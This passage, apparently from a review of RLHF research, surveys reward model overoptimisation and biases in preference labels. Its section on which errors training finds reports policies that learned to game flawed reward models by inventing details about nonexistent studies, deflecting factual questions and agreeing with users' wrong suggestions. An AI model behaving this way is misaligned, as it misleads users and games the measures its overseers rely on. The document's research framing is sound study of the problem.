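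best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × ln d)

The starting policy has a gold score of zero. The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly losses offset it. Both constants vary by method and reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

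With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

| d | KL (nats) | Samples needed (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The first six samples bring three-quarters of the possible gain. Drawing 22,000 would give answers no better than the best of six, and drawing 24 million would eliminate the gain.

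The curve for reinforcement learning is less symmetrical than the one for best-of-n. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so a safe KL limit found for one method can't be applied to the other. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the reward model's own score, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

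The value of b fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance at any size. The policy's size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its reward model score and gold score was almost the same.

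If the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would rise indefinitely, so something else must cause the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to distribution shift, described earlier, in which the reward model fails on answers unlike those it was trained on. This reading of b is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Their design also rules out label bias, because the same gold model produced the labels and measures quality.

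### Human raters and the same curve

Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar curve with people as the judges. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using PPO to optimise against an early version of their reward model with a range of KL penalties. Raters then compared the results with summaries the posters had written themselves. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation the raters' preferences fell increasingly below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were "anti-correlated with human preferences". The most heavily optimised policies had moved about 250 nats from the SFT model, far further than best-of-n could reach.

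This is the best evidence that the gold-model curve is not caused by using one neural network to judge another. However, it covers only one task and one early reward model, and the researchers' final policies were well short of the point where the decline begins.

In their measurements, the largest of the main reward models agreed with raters on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from a supervised model of 6.7 billion parameters, and on 62.3% of pairs from the policy trained with RLHF. Agreement among the raters themselves also dropped, from 70.8% to 60.4% (with a standard error of about 6 points on the second figure). At this moderate level of optimisation, the RLHF policy's pairs were probably harder for anyone to rank, and the 7-point loss can't all be attributed to the reward model.

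### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues repeated PPO with several KL penalties and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, as stopping it sooner would have. At a given KL divergence, a stronger penalty raised the reward model's score without a measurable gain in the gold score, so the gap between them widened. Lambert's textbook states the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be sensitive to the training settings.

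If this holds, β controls how far training goes, and choosing a good value requires knowing where the peak is. The reward model's score can't be used to find the peak, because it is still rising there. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a policy confined to a smaller region is still maximising a faulty score. It also notes that some recent large training runs for reasoning have dropped the penalty. At least one of these runs computed the reward with rules, so it was not exposed to the errors of a learned reward model.

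### Which errors training finds

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model method with current small models and examined what the policies had learned to do. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families against reward models built from the same two families. They used the average score of two larger reward models as the gold score. Judge models from a family not otherwise used in the experiment agreed with the gold score on about 86% of test pairs.

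After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the reward model's score had no matching gain in the gold score. This share grew during training, and in one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. But the gold score levelled off, losing at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, whereas in Gao and colleagues' work it had fallen. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their KL penalty, which fits the idea that a penalty works like early stopping. Their direct evidence is thin because it comes from a single run with a looser penalty. The gold score in that run fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, more than in the runs with tighter penalties but within the range of the main experiment.

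The two reward models used for training had been matched in accuracy, at 79.8% on held-out pairs, but training against them produced opposite faults. Wang and colleagues asked each policy 300 factual questions, and also asked it about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things.

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Made-up items given invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
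| Qwen | none (SFT only) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | none (SFT only) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model scored SFT models' answers with invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than those that admitted uncertainty. Policies trained against it invented details almost every time. The Llama reward model gave high scores to answers that seemed diligent, and policies trained against it learned to explain how to look up the answer instead of giving it. The reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs did not predict either outcome.

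A third error was that the reward models overrated responses that agreed with a wrong answer suggested by the user. These responses scored 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower on the gold score than responses that did not adopt the suggestion, but the reward models scored the two kinds about equally. Training hardly changed how often policies followed the suggestion, because switching between answers with equal reward model scores does not increase a policy's reward, however much the answers differ in quality. Training spreads an error when the reward model also scores the overrated answer higher than the alternatives the policy could have written.

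### How far a given number of labels can take the policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their curves depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

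The theory imagines a large stock of possible answers whose quality is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. Two separate limits then apply to any method:

- A policy within K nats of one that knows nothing about quality can gain at most σ√(2K) on average.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about the rest, and the best of 2pM normally distributed values averages no more than σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

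The smaller of the two limits applies. If σ is 1, p is 1% and there are 100,000 comparisons, the second limit is about 3.9. The first limit reaches that value at about 7.6 nats, so a larger KL budget can add nothing. Ten times as many labels would raise the second limit to about 4.5 and the useful KL budget by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Best-of-n uses about ln n − 1 nats, so this increase justifies roughly ten times as many samples. Labels and optimisation therefore have to increase together, and both have sharply diminishing returns.

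To test the prediction about M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 of its labels. For each of 128 new prompts they sampled 8,192 answers from a fixed language model, tried many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score. They then fitted several curves to these peaks. For the smallest reward model, with noise-free labels, the share of variation that each curve explained was:

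| Assumed growth with M | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The square root of the logarithm explained at least 94.7% in all ten combinations of model size, label noise and selection method. One selection method approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting the sampled answers with the formula for the ideal policy. In the noisy conditions, about a third of the labels were the reverse of the noise-free labels.

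The experiments are much stronger evidence for slow, logarithmic growth than for the square root. Over this range of M, √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is almost a straight line in ln M, so the top two rows are hard to tell apart. With the smallest reward model and noisy labels, plain ln M did slightly better. The researchers added labels by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the gains may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of labels. They also used no human labels and did not train a policy.

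The law ties the useful KL budget to the amount of data, whereas Gao and colleagues had to find the peak by experiment for each reward model. It also separates the point where improvement stops from the point where quality starts to fall. The proof that the limits are nearly attainable uses an ideal reward model, which scores each answer by its expected quality given the labels. If the labels give no information about an answer, it gets an average score. A policy that maximises these scores achieves, on average, exactly the quality they predict, so its quality levels off and never falls. A shortage of labels therefore limits the gain, but quality falls only if the reward model gives high scores that its labels do not justify.

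### Why a small average error is not enough

Such unjustified scores can be extremely rare and still ruin a policy. Suppose the SFT model writes three kinds of answer, and the reward model is wrong about only one:

| Kind of answer | Share of SFT answers | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The average size of the error is 0.001, and the reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs of different quality or equal quality consistently with the truth. The formula for the ideal policy gives the following results as the KL penalty weakens:

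| β | KL (nats) | Share of bad answers | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 4.4 | 60% | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 6.9 | 99.5% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A single rare error in the reward model can make answer quality rise and then collapse during training. At first the policy mostly shifts from ordinary answers to good ones. Once good answers dominate, it can raise its score further only by writing more of the bad answers that the reward model mistakenly scores above good ones, so quality falls.

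Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure regret, the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the one that training produces. For any average error above zero, there are some realistic training distributions on which a reward model with that error can produce a policy with high regret. Penalties such as KL do not remove the problem in general. They also prove that, on a given training distribution that covers all the answers, a small enough error guarantees low regret. In the example, the error would have to be well below 0.001, and even lower if the overrated answers were rarer.

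*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a case in which even a very small KL divergence gives no protection against the reward model's errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The case depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly larger errors become rarer. The probability of larger errors falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

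Suppose a policy behaves like the SFT model 99.5% of the time and otherwise picks answers that the reward model overrates by more than 1,000 points. This raises its average score by at least 5 points. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, a heavy tail, such answers make up one in a billion of the SFT model's output, and the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model is about 0.07 nats. If the chance is e^(−t), a light tail, they are so rare that the divergence is about 5 nats. With heavy tails, the policy can get the same gain with even less divergence by picking answers with larger errors and picking them less often. Its average score can therefore be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence approaches zero and its true quality stays the same.

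By contrast, when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that the ideal policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided quality itself has no upper limit. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or sampled texts, and most of the results looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. Making the best of these texts 1% of a policy's output would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only 0.03. Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out rare texts with extreme scores.

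Heavy tails therefore seem a poor explanation for the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent, as in the example above, where every score lies between 0 and 1 and the only overrated answers are the worst. Capping the scores would prevent the heavy-tailed failure but not this one.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

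DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, that have different loss functions. They ran each method at seven values of β and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries against human-written ones.

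In most settings, win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. With weak penalties, the best results came after training on a quarter of the data, and further training made the summaries worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the fit is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

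The mechanism is probably at least partly different. PPO samples new answers and reinforces those that the reward model overrates, whereas DPO in its basic form never samples from the policy during training. DPO can go wrong because its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the compared answers change relative to each other. Suppose there are three possible answers, and one rater prefers the first to the second while another prefers the reverse. A policy that splits its output evenly between those two minimises the loss, but so does one that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged, as long as the first two stay equally likely. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the training data.

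Among policies of the same size, the accuracy of the implied reward model had no discernible relation to the quality of the summaries. It predicted quality no better than the accuracy of separate reward models did.

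## What preference labels reward: clarity, simplicity and technical detail

The gold-model experiments excluded label bias by design, but human raters can introduce it, for example by choosing the simpler of two answers whether or not it is better. It is hard to tell whether raters do this, partly because "technical" covers several properties that raters may treat differently.

### Four things "technical" can mean

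A one-sentence version of Answer A in the salt example is "Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so the ice melts." Each row below changes one property of this sentence.

| Property | Answer A with that property changed |
|---|---|
| Specialist vocabulary | "Sodium chloride induces colligative freezing-point depression, so the solid phase melts." |
| Specificity | "Salt lowers the freezing point because its ions make it harder for water molecules to rejoin the crystal, so the ice melts." |
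| Qualification | "Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so the ice melts if it is warmer than about −21 °C." |
| Correctness | "Salt raises the freezing point of water, so the ice melts." |

The version with specialist vocabulary is harder to read and adds almost nothing. The specific and qualified versions add technical content. The wrong version is as easy to read as the original, and a rater who knows no chemistry might not notice the error.

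Technical vocabulary, mechanisms and exceptions tend to occur together in real answers, because someone who knows a subject well usually includes all three. If answers with jargon win more often, raters may be responding to any of them. The kind of qualification also matters. Experiments have mostly tested qualifications that express the writer's confidence, such as "I'm not entirely sure", rather than those that give information about the subject, such as "above about −21 °C" in an answer about salt.

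### When a rater cannot check the answer

Checking the −21 °C figure takes a search or some chemistry, but anyone can see that answer A is easier to read. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters look for shortcuts, and so rely more on fluency and style than on facts that take effort to verify. This is often reasonable with ordinary writing, because people who understand a subject tend to explain it clearly and confidently. But clarity and confidence become poor clues to accuracy once training has taught a policy to produce them regardless of content.

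Suppose a correct answer is harder to read than a wrong one, and 30% of raters can check the facts and always choose the correct answer. The other 70% judge by ease of reading and choose the wrong answer 80% of the time. The correct answer then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of the votes, and a well-fitted reward model scores the wrong one higher by ln(56/44), or about 0.24. If each label is instead the majority vote of three such raters, the correct answer wins only 41% of the time. It would get more than half of the individual votes only if more than 37.5% of raters could check the facts.

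Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023 to test how much raters depend on such clues. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the prompt did.

The researchers also included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad first impression of an answer seems to have affected how they judged its facts.

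In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. They told the models to use long words and technical terms for complex language, and to write as if talking to a child for simple language. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the resulting 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them.

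| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers: answers with factual errors | Researchers: answers with factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers found far fewer errors than the researchers in every row, even though they had been told to look facts up. They also got the effect of assertiveness backwards, finding about a third as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the researchers found about twice as many. Complexity made no significant difference to the rate of errors the crowdworkers found. The researchers' figures are based on 60 answers or fewer per row, so the gap between 25.0% and 18.6% is about four answers.

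Overall quality ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with complexity (0.53), whereas we would expect them to fall with complexity if raters simply penalized complex language. But raters also perceived complex answers as more assertive, so the two effects are hard to separate, and people may perceive an answer as more assertive because it is good. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and adults have good reason to dislike a news summary written for a child. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about how confidence affects ratings than about how technical detail does.

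Reward models show a similar bias towards confident wording, so an answer can score lower for admitting uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most near the top of current benchmarks, on questions with known answers. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". When X was wrong, all five models significantly favoured the confident version. When the researchers added the hedge only to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. The hedge carries no technical information, so the result doesn't show that reward models also penalise a technical condition such as a temperature limit.

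Fein and colleagues also found that reward models can penalise length too much. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a model expand them to about 477 words without changing the answer. An older reward model was more likely to prefer a correct solution to a wrong one when the correct solution was long. Several newer models, trained on data meant to remove a preference for length, were less likely to prefer the correct solution when it was long. The extra words added no content, but a reward model that penalises length might also penalise an answer that needs more words to be exact.

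### Jargon and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the most direct test of vocabulary and specificity, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that reward models might overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they used 100 queries and made two answers to each query that differed mainly in that feature.

Each jargon pair began with GPT-4o's answer to a question from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o rewrote the answer for technically proficient readers, using specialist terms, and then rewrote that version in everyday language. The pair consisted of the two rewrites, because an original and a rewrite could differ in ways other than jargon.

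Each vagueness pair consisted of two answers to a research question about language technology. One answer covered many aspects of the topic briefly, and the other covered the most relevant aspect in depth at about the same length. These pairs vary specificity, while the jargon pairs vary specialist vocabulary.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain judged the jargon pairs. Judging the vagueness pairs required knowledge of the field, so three of the researchers did it. The team then scored every pair with four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs.

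People chose the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models did so in 47.5%. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than the researchers did. For both features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. If their choices on the jargon pairs had been unrelated to people's, we would expect them to disagree on about 49% of pairs (0.209 × 0.525 + 0.791 × 0.475). On this evidence, the reward models were no better than chance at predicting when people would prefer jargon.

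These results count against the simple theory that preference labels penalise technical language and reward models learn to do the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data and found that, when only one answer contained jargon, it had won 54.4% of the time. If jargon had been the only difference, this would correspond to a score gap of just 0.18 in its favour. When the content was held roughly constant, the reward models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did.

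If jargon usually comes with better content, that could explain the difference between 54.4% in the training labels and 20.9% in the controlled pairs. Raters may have chosen those answers for their content, while the reward models also learned to score jargon highly. The researchers suggest another explanation, that jargon stands out more when it is the main difference between two answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Skywork as a combination of datasets labelled by people and by language models, so the 54.4% may not reflect human preferences alone.

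The vagueness result supports a different concern, that reward models undervalue specific information. A policy trained against these four models could raise its score by replacing one well-explained mechanism with a survey of many topics, and it might use more specialist terms in the survey. Three commercial language models used as judges also chose vague answers more often than people did, so replacing the reward model with a general-purpose judge would not necessarily help.

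Two things weaken this result. The people who judged the vagueness pairs had designed the study and regarded vagueness as a flaw. Formatting may also have affected the result. In the printed example, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is continuous prose. The same reward models chose the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time.

The labels also do not clearly explain the reward models' preference for vagueness. The correlation between vagueness and being chosen was about the same in the training data as in the researchers' own judgements, which went against vague responses. If the labels are not the cause, the problem is in what the reward models learned from them, and collecting more labels of the same kind might not correct it. The researchers suggest that raters penalise vague claims less because such claims are harder to prove wrong, but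 they did not test this.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove each preference by giving the reward models examples in which the feature loses. To correct a preference for jargon, they took these steps:

1. Find pairs in the training data in which neither answer contains jargon.
2. Have GPT-4o add jargon to the answer that raters rejected.
3. Keep the original label, so that the plain answer still wins.
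4. Train the existing reward model further on 750 of these pairs, along with 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

For vagueness, they used 1,000 new pairs and no ordinary examples. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
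| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The method clearly reduced disagreement for jargon and vagueness but not for the other three features. Scores on *RewardBench*, the older of the two benchmarks discussed earlier, hardly changed. When the researchers combined the examples for length, jargon and vagueness, the reward models scored answers with jargon higher just over 23% of the time and vague answers higher 38.5% of the time, and their *RewardBench* scores fell by about 0.9% on average.

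After retraining, the reward models chose jargon about as often as people did, in roughly 22% of pairs, but they disagreed with people on at least 33% of pairs. If both chose jargon at that 22% rate but their choices were unrelated, they would disagree on about 34%. The reward models seem to have learned to choose jargon less often without learning when it is appropriate.

The reward models had little chance to learn this from the training examples, because jargon appeared only in losing answers. The corrected models may therefore serve chemists worse when they ask questions in technical terms. GPT-4o wrote both the training examples and the test pairs from the same instructions, so part of the gain could come from recognising its rewriting style. The researchers did not train a policy against the corrected reward models, so we don't know whether the correction would last under optimisation.

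### How rating schemes treat complexity

A single choice between two answers combines judgments of all these properties. In some rating schemes, people score each property separately. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people score each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and published 21,362 scored answers. They found the following correlations with overall helpfulness.

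| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 |

Raters tended to score more complex answers as slightly more helpful overall, but the correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in helpfulness. It combines answers to different prompts, so it doesn't show how raters compare a simpler and a more complex answer to the same prompt. Raters also agreed much less about complexity than about helpfulness (0.43 against 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), and noisy scores lower a correlation.

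The 0.94 correlation for correctness shows that raters valued answers they believed to be correct, but the effect on training depends on how often they were right. The correlation may also partly reflect raters' overall impressions, because the same people supplied both scores, and Hosking and colleagues found that an overall impression can affect how many errors a rater reports. The raters also lacked programming expertise, so HelpSteer2 removed prompts that contained code.

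Separate scores let developers choose what to reward. For one HelpSteer2 reward model, the best-scoring weights on *RewardBench* included +0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity, which favours sophisticated but short answers. Wang and colleagues tuned the weights on that benchmark, and using the helpfulness score alone lowered the result by only about 1%, so these exact weights matter less than the ability to set them.

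HelpSteer3-Preference went back to asking raters to choose between answers, but gave them written rules for choosing. Raters first scored each answer's complexity from 1, for language a young child could follow, to 5, for answers that require postgraduate expertise. This score was normally not supposed to affect which answer they preferred, but Wang and colleagues told raters to penalise an answer that was significantly more or less complex than the prompt called for. An answer in basic terms to a request for PhD-level detail lost points for completeness. A highly technical answer lost points for clarity if an average adult would struggle with it and a more accessible answer was possible.

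This is a better rule than a general preference for simplicity, but in its example of an overly simple answer, someone has specifically asked for an advanced one, whereas an answer can be faulted as too technical without any request for simplicity. Most people don't state their level when they ask a question. Raters also learned that they should generally prefer answers that are easier to understand, and slightly favour the shorter answer in a tie.

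Under these rules, a rater who thinks answer A is complete could reasonably prefer it to answer B because A is shorter and easier to read. But a rater who knows that road salt fails in very cold weather could decide that A lacks key information and choose B. The choice depends on what the rater knows, which may be why HelpSteer3 required raters to have a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions and software engineering work experience for code.

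The raters' short explanations of their choices suggest that correctness matters more for science and mathematics questions than for general prompts. Words related to correctness appeared in 62.4% and 49.4% of explanations respectively, and words related to complexity in 10.7% and 8.6%. The raters' expertise may not explain these differences, because the questions differed too. The dataset excludes requests for medical, legal or financial advice, where a missing caveat could do the most harm.

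### Disagreement about technical depth

Even careful raters may want different levels of detail. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied individual votes in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four raters each. Not counting trivial differences, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. Three of the researchers then classified the causes of 50 disagreements from each dataset, often finding more than one per disagreement.

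| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |

Complexity here means the expertise an answer assumes and its technical depth. In one example, a user asks for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat for someone who has only overheard the phrase. One answer discusses the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other says only that the thought experiment shows the apparent absurdity of applying quantum mechanics. The 10% is only five cases in each dataset, but it probably understates disagreements over technical content, because the researchers' definition of verbosity includes the amount of detail and explanation. A dispute about whether to include a mechanism could therefore be classed as either complexity or verbosity.

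A small experiment suggests that both sides of such a dispute can be right. In *ExPerT* (2026), 16 people rated answers to questions they had previously asked about chemistry, computer science or business. Their average satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 when the model knew their level of expertise, and lower when it did not. No single level of technical depth would have suited everyone, but 16 mostly young people provide only weak evidence of how much difference knowing a reader's expertise makes.

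An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score for all readers, and common ways of combining votes exaggerate the majority's preference. In the salt example, 70% of raters prefer A, so training on individual votes gives a score gap of 0.85. If developers instead collect three votes per pair and keep only the majority choice, A wins 78.4% of the time and the gap grows to 1.29. With β at 0.2, the ideal policy's odds of writing A rise from 69:1 to about 630:1.

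Reward model scores don't reflect such disagreements well. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict combined HelpSteer2 scores, then compared its scores for pairs of answers. The average difference was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.34 when they strongly disagreed. The researchers argue that developers should keep the individual votes and train reward models to predict a range of scores. Developers could take a wide range as a sign that readers disagree, but the policy would still need information about its reader to choose the right depth.

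### Experts and other raters

The best test of whether expertise changes the labels would be to have specialists and ordinary raters judge the same pairs of technical answers. Few such comparisons seem to have been published, and the closest ones each fall short in some way.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) collected 20,832 votes on answers to questions about scientific literature. The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. When a second expert from a closely related field judged the same pair of answers, the two agreed 82% of the time. Experts who judged a pair again at least two weeks later made the same choice 94% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but they judged different tasks and different models, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of expertise.

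Search Arena, where general users vote on answers from models that search the web, offers a more informative comparison. The figures below are estimates of how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for the model's strength. A positive number means voters favoured the feature.

| Feature | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.16 | 0.29 |
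| Citations that are irrelevant or contradict the claim | −0.15 | 0.27 |
| Greater length | 0.14 | 0.33 |

General users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, while researchers penalised the irrelevant ones. This would fit with researchers checking citations and general users treating them as a sign of quality. But the difference could also come from the sites themselves. SciArena, where the researchers voted, removed most formatting from its answers. Its voters also asked questions about research, which may have made them more careful.

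SciArena's voters also seem to care about technical content. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes that compared OpenAI's o3 with other strong models, and listed o3's detailed accounts of the cited papers and precise terminology among its strengths. In a separate set of 100 poor or losing answers, they identified five common faults, one of which was a lack of detail, including missing mechanisms and quantities. Both findings are the researchers' interpretations of the answers, so they cannot establish which property decided the votes.

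Expertise is also narrow. When three of the researchers reviewed 150 votes from SciArena's wider community, they could not assess 17 because they didn't know the subject well enough. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a small exercise in which experts reconsidered judgements that differed from a language model's. Experts judging questions close to their field switched to the model's judgement more often than those judging questions in their exact area. Some of those changes may have been improvements, but a label from someone with a related degree may be less independent of the model than it appears.

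Studies on other subjects have compared expert and non-expert ratings directly. In a study of supportive conversations, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers found that replies showed strong signs of understanding the other person's feelings in 50% of conversations, while experts found this in 20%. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) is closer to technical advice because it covers abuse carried out through phones, accounts and other technology. Ordinary participants did not rate answers that experts had called perfect as detectably easier to act on than other answers, but the study had only 22 perfect answers and could have missed a real difference.

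Together, these studies make it likely that experts and other raters reward different things, at least where quality is hard to see. They don't show that non-experts prefer less technical answers. The clearest difference is in how voters treat bad citations, which concerns correctness rather than technical detail.

### Whether a label records a preference

A rater who has no view on which technical answer is better must still choose one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether labels express real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They divide responses into four types and propose a different treatment for each.

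| Type of response | What it means | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the task, or the task is faulty | Fix the task or screen raters |
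| Genuine preference | The rater has a fairly stable view | Use it for training and preserve real disagreement |

To tell these apart, the researchers recommend repeating some items later, rewording them without changing their meaning, reversing the order of the answers and asking several questions about the same underlying value. They applied some of these tests to two existing datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In one, PRISM, 19.9% of near-identical items rated by the same person received scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

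Technical wording may have contributed to some of the inconsistencies. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to essentially the same request in different technical language. Across pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

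These datasets concern values and harm, so the rates may not apply to answers about chemistry or code. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements are sound when one answer is plainly better, and that nobody has yet shown that filtering raters this way improves a reward model. They classify inconsistent ratings partly by content. For instance, they treat different scores for a greeting as a sign that the rater had no view, because there is little in a greeting to have a view about.

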